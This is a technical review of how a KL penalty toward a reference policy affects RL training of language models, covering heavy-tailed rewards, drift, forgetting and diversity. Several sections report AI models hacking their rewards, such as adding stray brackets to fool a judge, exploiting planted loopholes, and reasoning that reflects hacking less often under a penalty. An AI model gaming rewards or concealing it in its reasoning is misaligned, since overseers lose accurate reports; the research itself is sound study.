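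| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Nats from the heavy-tailed reference | Nats from the light-tailed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Gaining 10 points of reward requires a KL divergence of 10 nats from the light-tailed reference but almost none from the heavy-tailed one. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β doesn't prevent this. When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, the normalising constant Z of the tilted distribution is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

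If the true reward is light-tailed, the gain in proxy reward also brings almost no gain in true reward. For a given KL divergence, tilting the reference towards the true reward gives the highest average true reward. Kwa and colleagues show that this maximum approaches the reference's average as the divergence goes to zero. A policy at 0.0003 nats therefore can't be much better than the reference, however high its proxy reward. They use the term catastrophic Goodhart for a high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward.

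The picture is much better when the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and are independent under the reference. The tilt then splits into two factors:

exp( r(y)/β ) = exp( v(y)/β ) · exp( ε(y)/β )

If the error in the reward is independent of the true reward v under the reference policy, the trained policy has the same distribution of true reward as if developers had trained on v directly with the same β. If v and the error are both normally distributed with variance 1, then at β = 0.5 each rises by 2 on average. Half of the apparent improvement is therefore real, and the policy moves 4 nats from the reference instead of the 2 it would have moved without the error. If the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β can raise its average without limit.

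Kwa and colleagues find the same division when a developer selects outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true reward returns to the reference's as the threshold rises, since nearly every output that passes does so because of a huge error. In a similar model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) even finds that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

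### The tails depend on the reference

The theorems concern the distribution of reward over the reference's outputs, which depends on both the reward model and the reference. A reward model may give an absurd score to some string, but this matters little if the reference almost never produces that string. Changing the reference, for example to a safety-tuned model, can therefore make the distribution's tail lighter or heavier without any change to the reward model.

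Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Starling therefore looked safer with Llama as the reference than with a uniform distribution over tokens.

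Sampling gives little information about very rare outputs, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence received about 2.2, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.026. Selecting the highest-scoring of Llama's ordinary outputs would raise it far more for the same divergence.

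This is reassuring about these two models but doesn't settle the question. A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include anything rarer than one in 16,000, but the heavy tail in the table matters at probabilities of one in a trillion. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible strings. A model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so it can't strictly have a heavy tail. The practical question is whether its tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach.

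Kwa and colleagues also point out that the policies in their proof are only one family of high-reward policies, and reinforcement learning may never find them. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because making a rare hack more extreme then adds reward without using more of the KL budget. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes this problem but can hide how bad the worst outcomes are. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

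The weakest part of this reassuring result is the assumption that errors are independent of quality. If errors were independent and light-tailed, the true reward should never have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so that the outputs the reward model most overrates are also bad ones. Gao and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion, noting that with independent, well-behaved noise the true reward would keep rising with the proxy.

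The result is hard to recover under weaker assumptions. Suppose the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extremely high scores then picks middling answers with large positive errors, because those are more common than answers good enough to deserve such scores. Light tails are therefore not enough to make a KL penalty work, and the observed hacking can be explained without heavy tails.

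### Measuring drift over states

A policy that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference at each step and still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the policy administers slightly less than the reference at each step. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

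One proposal is to penalise the divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference policy. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it encounters, or of those situations and the actions it takes in them, with later steps given less weight. In the insulin example, comparing occupancy measures reveals the unhealthy glucose levels that comparing doses misses.

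They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π, ρ) = E_π[ π/ρ ] − 1

This makes rare, extreme changes very expensive. The policy in the second row of the heavy-tail table is 0.02 nats from its reference, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits how much a policy can raise its average reward:

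gain ≤ √( χ² · variance of the reward under the reference )

A limit on the chi-squared divergence rules out unlimited gains in the proxy reward even for some heavy-tailed rewards, as long as the variance is finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for penalties based on the Rényi divergence, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). Its guarantee covers some tails heavier than an exponential but not power laws. Both results limit how far the proxy reward can be inflated, but they don't show that the true reward improves.

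Laidlaw and colleagues do give a bound on the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation c above zero under the reference. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ]

If the correlation is 0.9, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 instead, this lower bound falls to 0.14. With a divergence of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the bound is negative, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

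They tested these ideas in five settings with flawed rewards. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. A policy trained without a penalty blocked the motorway's slip roads to keep the main traffic moving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

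| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL over actions | Chi-squared over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Small grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every kind of penalty prevented the worst outcomes. The ordinary KL penalty barely improved on the reference in the pandemic simulation and did slightly worse than it for glucose. The penalty over states and actions did much better than the reference for glucose, scoring close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best coefficient for each method, which a developer without access to it couldn't do.

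For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two ways of measuring drift are equivalent, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. The only remaining change is from KL to chi-squared, which made a difference of 0.13 points, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Part of the problem comes from averaging drift over steps, since limiting the total drift would also limit how far the distribution of situations can move.

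### Training on rewards that models can exploit

Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on how much a KL penalty helps. The clearest success comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answer, and in the other a small language model was given the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems the policies actually solved.

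| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty limited the hacking and prevented the larger policy's collapse. When the program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger policy's. The results for the larger policy come from single runs, but the gap between 1.9% and 55.5% is too wide for chance alone to explain.

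The last column shows a method that uses no reference and instead penalises the size of the reward's gradient. This steers training towards the same flat regions that reference resets seem to find. It did best in all four cases. On the general instructions of AlpacaFarm, it won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at three model sizes, while training without any penalty won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2%. The KL penalty scored in between, so it was useful there but less effective than the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a wrong answer if the proxy reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

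*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism of the penalty after varying β for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts. A larger β kept the policy near the reference but reduced exploration. The penalty controls how far the policy moves and treats all directions alike. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, and reached a higher peak of true reward at a moderate KL divergence.

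*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated rule systems with planted loopholes and measured how many they found. Adding a penalty for drifting from the reference changed training only marginally, as did an entropy bonus. A loophole that the model can exploit with ordinary, plausible behaviour may need very little drift, whereas the stray brackets in the mathematics experiment were improbable under the reference. That would explain the different results, but neither paper tested it.

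The underlying problem persists with current reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They then changed the reward during training by having a language model read samples of the policy's answers, look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and write penalties for them. This allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results, which suggests that correcting the reward can achieve things that keeping the policy close to the reference can't.

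### Hacks that the reference already produces

Sometimes a checker accepts both the correct answer and a particular wrong one. If both earn a reward of 1, the log-odds rule keeps their relative frequency the same as in the reference. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state in *Wrong the Same Way* that, on each prompt and for every positive β, hacks make up the same share of accepted answers under the optimal policy as under the reference. If the reference passes half the time and an eighth of its passes are hacks, about 6% of its outputs are hacks. Training that raises the pass rate to nearly 100% doubles this to about 12%. A different β changes only how far the pass rate rises.

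Real training can depart from this in either direction, because all prompts share the same weights. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt but rejects it on most others, the rejections also make that answer less likely on the prompt where it would have passed. If the checker accepts it everywhere, training on every prompt makes it more likely.

Li and colleagues tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a network small enough that they could calculate every output's probability. Hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers at the start. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced that share to about 2.5% and raised accuracy to about 98%. With β raised to 0.3, the share did not fall and accuracy was 82%, because the penalty preserved the reference's hacks along with its correct answers.

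When one wrong answer passed on every problem, the hack share could rise by 60 percentage points at a higher learning rate. A pull towards the reference should help in such a case. A developer would therefore want to know whether the reference's mix of accepted answers is better or worse than the mix training would reach without that pull. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its initial training, so the effects may differ in size in large models.

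The penalty can also affect whether people notice hacking. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), the Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models learned to hack their reward with or without a KL penalty, but their written reasoning reflected the hacking less often with the penalty. The team ran three random seeds with Olmo-3-32B and one with Qwen-2.5-32B. Qwen's reasoning often failed to reflect the hacking even without the penalty. The team calls the work a small follow-up in a narrow setting. They haven't settled on an explanation for the effect and don't know whether leading developers train in a way that would produce it.

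## Does the reference limit what training can teach?

A penalty on drift also makes new behaviour harder to teach. An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, but language models give every token some probability. Zeros arise only when developers restrict the reference, for example by cutting off its least likely tokens. For nearly all outputs, the difficulty depends on how improbable they are under the reference.

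Take the earlier case of a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The odds of success start at 1 to 999,999 and the tilt multiplies them by exp(1/β), so the best policy reaches 50% only if

β ≤ 1 / log(999,999) ≈ 0.072

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore raises the best policy's success rate from about 2% to about 99.8%. The table gives the threshold for other starting points.

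| Success rate of the reference | Largest β that allows 50% | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.145 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.036 | 1 trillion |

The penalty is easy to weaken by halving β, but nobody can draw a trillion answers to one problem. At β = 0.001, the coefficient in DeepSeek-R1, the optimum could reach a 50% success rate even if the reference succeeded only once in 10^434 attempts. A weak penalty therefore rules out almost nothing that training could find by sampling. If tuned models hit a ceiling, limited sampling may be the cause, and a ceiling that appears without a penalty can't be caused by the reference.

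### Do tuned models solve anything new?

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all.

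*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compares models before and after training on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its tuned version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

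With enough attempts, a model may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found valid reasoning for five of six such problems with the base model and four of six with the tuned one. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

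SimpleRL-Zoo kept the KL penalty, while DAPO and Liu and colleagues dropped it. Tuned models from all three recipes fell behind their base models at large k. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without the penalty. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
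|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With no reference in the objective, accuracy rose while the number of solvable problems slowly fell. When the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. They tried only one coefficient, but the result doesn't support the idea that the reference causes the ceiling and that dropping it would help.

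The optimum of the penalised objective doesn't lose solvable problems either. The tilt never lowers the odds of passing, so the optimum's pass rate on each problem is at least the reference's, and so is its pass@k for every k. A fall in pass@k therefore means that training has missed the optimum. All problems share the same weights, so updates that help with common problems can make rare successes rarer still, and training may never sample those successes and correct the decline.

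Two other results from Yue and colleagues fit this explanation. Drawing 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 during training raised pass@128 slightly. Supervised training on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a far larger effect, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k above its base model's at every k. The network could learn new solutions, but it needed examples it was unlikely to produce itself.

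A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), also attributes the limit to sampling. If none of the sampled answers to a problem is correct, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce, and this happens on exactly the problems at the edge of the model's ability. The paper argues that a curriculum, which usually takes a model from easier problems to harder ones, can move that edge. If practice on easier problems raised success on a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, about one in 63 batches of 16 answers would contain a correct one, instead of one in 62,500.

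A fixed reference could undo some of that progress, because the KL penalty is still measured against the reference's one-in-a-million chance of solving the hard problem, however the policy learned to solve it. Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy, as in ProRL, avoids this.

### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) found that a KL penalty held back learning. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct total. The important errors came at a few "critical tokens", where the model had to copy the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong total, and the pretrained model was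 much less certain there than elsewhere.

An ordinary KL penalty has the same coefficient at every token. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied it by the reference's certainty raised to a power. Certainty runs from 0, when all tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. With their exponent of 150, a token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of the penalty, and one with certainty 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. The policy can then change freely where the reference's certainty was lower, while the penalty still limits changes to the routine steps.

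This version learned the longer additions significantly better. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at a critical token often rose and then fell back to where it had started.

The ordinary penalty was very strong, however, with a coefficient of 5 for a reward of at most 1. If both are on the same scale, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by only e^0.2, or about 1.22. The pretrained model already got 49% of additions of two eight-digit numbers right, so the best policy would reach only about 54%. A smaller coefficient might have worked as well as the new method, but Vassoyan and colleagues varied only the exponent. Performance dropped drastically at an exponent of 10,000, which removes more than 99% of the penalty even at a certainty of 0.9995. This suggests that the penalty on routine tokens was useful.

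Weighting by certainty can't help when the reference is confidently wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. The altered algebra that Kaczér and colleagues tested was probably such a case, because the aligned model would have been highly confident that a plus sign meant addition.

### Drift and the loss of old skills

Training on one task can destroy a model's ability to do others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lambert describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with absolute directions had to follow relative ones. Supervised fine-tuning cut per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

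Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of training more systematically, using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested old skills on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the models lost old skills as they gained new ones, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

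The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. Unlike the size of the weight change, the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models predicted it consistently, even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve in this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Lambert quotes a much higher R² of 0.96 from a toy experiment. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score 100%. Forgetting on the clothing images followed the same curve for supervised and reinforcement learning.

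Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test cause and effect. They calculated the perfectly accurate label probabilities closest to the original network's, then trained on labels drawn from them. The network forgot less with this supervised training than with reinforcement learning. When closeness is measured by reverse KL divergence, the closest distribution is the filtered model, which is the original network's own answers with the wrong ones removed.

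These results are good evidence that drift matters, but they don't directly support the usual penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the forward divergence, which, unlike the usual penalty, grows quickly when the tuned model stops producing some of the starting model's outputs.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty reduces forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much performance fell on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety tests. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the penalty, by setting β to 0 instead of 0.05, made little difference to the balance between gains on the trained task and losses elsewhere, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.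 The penalty was therefore not the main reason that reinforcement learning preserved old skills.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

In a policy with one adjustable weight per answer, reward training changes the weight of each answer y at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). Supervised fine-tuning on y changes that answer's weight at the rate 1 − π(y).

If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, reinforcement learning raises its logit at a rate of at most a millionth, while fine-tuning on that answer raises it at a rate of almost 1. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly reweights answers that the model already gives, while fine-tuning can shift the model strongly towards text it would hardly ever write. The reinforcement learning rate is multiplied by π(y), the model's current probability of the answer, which protects old behaviour but also explains why reward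 training so rarely finds a new solution.

In the earlier example, the policy starts with 30% on one correct answer and 10% on another. When unpenalised reward training reaches a 99% pass rate, the policy is about 1.02 nats from where it began, while the closest policy with that pass rate is 0.86 nats away. Fine-tuning on the rarer correct answer until it has 99% of the probability moves the policy about 2.2 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution. In this example it only comes near, because the common correct answer gains probability partly at the expense of the rare one.

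Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by comparing algorithms with and without each. According to Lambert, training on the model's own samples explained the whole difference, and making wrong answers less likely had no discernible effect.

An objective based on the reverse KL divergence can preserve old skills, even though that divergence tolerates dropping parts of the target distribution. Chen and colleagues examined this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy was a single curve, it had to move from the old position to the new one, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised training did. When the policy had two curves, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other largely unchanged, while supervised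 training took probability from the old curve to cover the new one. A language model has many separate skills, so the two-curve version is probably the better analogy, though it is far simpler than a real network.

The two studies disagree about how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned on its own correct answers. Those answers are samples from the filtered model, so the toy result of Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that the model should forget very little. But when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers, collected before training, the models forgot considerably more than they did with reinforcement learning for the same gain. One possible reason is that a network trained for several passes on a fixed set of samples memorises those samples instead of learning the distribution they came from. Collecting new samples at the start of each pass reduced forgetting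 substantially, which fits that explanation. It also takes less compute than sampling at every step.

### What is left for an explicit penalty

A model's own samples don't protect everything, as the Llama results on instruction following suggest. But the usual penalty has a blind spot too, because it measures drift only on the prompts in the training set, and many old skills never come up there. The developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, added a further term to the penalised objective:

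γ · E[ log π(x) ]

Here x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the term's weight. Lambert says the term was meant to repair losses on public language benchmarks. It protects a wider range of abilities than a penalty on the training prompts can, but developers need suitable text to train on.

An explicit penalty should matter more in supervised fine-tuning, where the training text comes from outside the model. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) taught models 1,176 facts about housing law. Each example contained a yes-or-no answer, a legal citation and a few connecting words. The citations made up 81% of the tokens and the answers 5%. One method applied the ordinary supervised loss only to the answers, and a KL penalty towards the base model to the remaining tokens.

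The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The first column gives the chance that the model ranks a jurisdiction where the answer is yes above one where it is no, so guessing scores 50%. The other columns show how often the model ranks the right citation above nine wrong ones.

| Training | Answers, trained jurisdictions | Citations, trained jurisdictions | Citations, other jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
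| None | 56.0% | 58.0% | 75.2% |
| Supervised loss on everything | 65.2% | 98.8% | 58.3% |
| Supervised loss and KL penalty on everything | 65.2% | 98.0% | 63.1% |
| Supervised loss on answers only | 76.8% | 37.9% | 35.5% |
| Supervised loss on answers, KL penalty on the rest | 74.6% | 58.1% | 73.9% |

When the penalty applied to everything but the answers, the model kept almost all its knowledge of other jurisdictions' citations but learned none of the new ones. Heimann and Jacob conclude that this method preserves old knowledge by giving up new knowledge. But the model didn't learn the new citations without the penalty either, so the missing supervised loss explains that failure. The penalty itself prevented the collapse in the fourth row and lowered the score on the answers by about two points.

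Applying the penalty to every token alongside the ordinary loss barely affected learning. It helped Qwen retain citations from other jurisdictions, but with Llama 3.1-8B the retention score fell from 71.2% to 66.5%. The best penalty strength depended on the data. When Heimann and Jacob varied the penalty on the non-answer tokens, a small coefficient gave the best answers on housing law, but zero was best on statutes with deliberately altered numbers, where the model had to replace what it had already learned.

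## Does the reference preserve diversity?

Preserving variety was one of the original reasons for the KL penalty, and it is still a reason to use one when a program can check every answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that the policy can't collapse onto a few outputs, because if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the tilted distribution. However, that probability can be far too small to matter. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then with β = 0.001, as in DeepSeek-R1, the optimal policy makes the first answer e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as the second.

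*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from such calculations that the optimal policy under the penalised objective is often narrow. If so, training that reduces variety may be optimising the objective correctly.

### Common answers and better answers

By the log-odds rule, if the reference writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal policy does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio.

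A rarer answer with a higher reward becomes exactly as common as a more familiar one at a single value of β:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability under the reference)

In one simulation, the two best answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. According to the formula, the trained policy should give them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, it favoured the first answer, which was more likely under the reference, at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer at β = 0.10. With three or more good answers, each pair usually has its own balancing value, so no single β makes them all equally common.

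Whether this counts as collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse if every high-reward output has high probability, and by that definition a ratio of 15 to 1 is a failure. Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep the reference's proportions, which the objective does whenever rewards are equal. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference's variety among equally rewarded answers, but it can't add variety that the reference lacks.

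GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, across a range of coefficients. Most settled on 1, which the base model favours, but some settled on 2. The theory doesn't fully explain this loss of variety, because the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

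### Changing the direction of the divergence

A common suggestion is to penalise the forward KL divergence instead, since it punishes a policy for dropping outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this also leaves equally rewarded answers in the reference's proportions. When rewards differ, the forward penalty suppresses the lower-rewarded answer less than the reverse penalty does. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the second answer keeps about 0.5% of the probability at β = 0.001, which is vastly more than under the reverse penalty, but the policy still gives the first answer almost every time.

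Other researchers do blame the reverse direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing under GRPO to reverse KL minimisation, which reinforces the first successful solution found during training. It proposes an approximation to forward KL minimisation instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the choice of divergence a neglected key to the problem.

Part of the disagreement arises because a divergence can be used either as a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, which helps determine the optimum, or as a measure of distance from a chosen target, which affects how training approaches that target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that minimising the forward or reverse divergence leads to the same target if the policy can represent it. They also prove that adding a forward penalty to the reward is not the same as minimising the forward divergence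 from any fixed target. The direction matters more when the policy can't represent the target, as in Dymetman's tiny example.

*SAGE* (2026) argues that switching to a forward penalty or removing the penalty can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers accuracy on the first attempt. It reshapes the reference distribution instead.

### Paying more for rare good answers

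GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward, which puts diversity into the objective, as some of Korbak's critics had wanted. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the method picks the one most likely under the reference, z, and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

r(z) + β · log( ρ(z) / ρ(y) )

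Putting this adjusted reward into the tilted distribution cancels ρ(y), so every good answer has the same weight, ρ(z) · exp(r(z)/β). Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. The adjustment can be tiny. With β = 0.001, a correct answer that is a third as likely as z gets a reward of 1.0011 instead of 1.

In the three-answer example with reference A and a threshold of 2, the good answer and the nonsense both pass the threshold. At β = 2, MARA raises the share of nonsense from 9.4% to 29%, because the reference's lower probability for the nonsense no longer keeps its share below the good answer's. At β = 0.5, MARA lowers the share of nonsense from 98.7% to 43%, because its inflated score no longer gives it an advantage. MARA therefore limits the damage from extreme scores, but the reference no longer protects against bad answers that pass the threshold.

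On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative requests. They counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave and scored the answers with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO in the table is a relative of GRPO.

| Training | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
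|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version gave the best quality and the most kinds of answer, though the standard error of each count is about 0.25. Neither version restored the semantic diversity of the untrained model. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of kinds, so there was little collapse to repair in this task. In two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a strong existing method, but broader measures of structural variety hardly changed.

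*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward term, and treats the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If two outcomes have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, their probabilities end up at about 53% and 47%. The method is simple to apply when the outcome is a number, but an essay has no obvious outcome whose probability one could estimate.

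### When people disagree about the answer

Some prompts have no correct answer, and people's preferences differ. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a tuned model reproduces those differences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher than B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. A model trained on reward alone would produce A every time, even if only 51% of people preferred it.

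With a KL penalty, the odds of A against B at the optimum are

(odds under the reference) × (60/40)^(1/β)

The table gives the percentages of A and B after ideal training.

| Reference, A/B | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 80/20 | 86/14 | 99.6/0.4 |
| 20/80 | 27/73 | 94/6 |

In the table, only the uniform reference with β = 1 returns the original 60/40 split. (The value 1 is meaningful because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the reward.) With the 80/20 reference, no β gives 60/40, since even an infinitely strong penalty leaves A at 80%. With the 20/80 reference, a β of about 0.23 would give 60/40, but a question with different proportions would usually need a different β. At β = 1, that reference makes the model mostly give the minority answer. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority answer almost disappears, preference collapse.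 They show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same broad family doesn't remove the reference's influence.

Matching these proportions isn't obviously the right goal. If each user gets one answer and users' preferences are split as the raters' are, always giving A pleases 60% of users, while giving A 60% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching makes more sense when the model represents a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the decision depends on how many customers want each.

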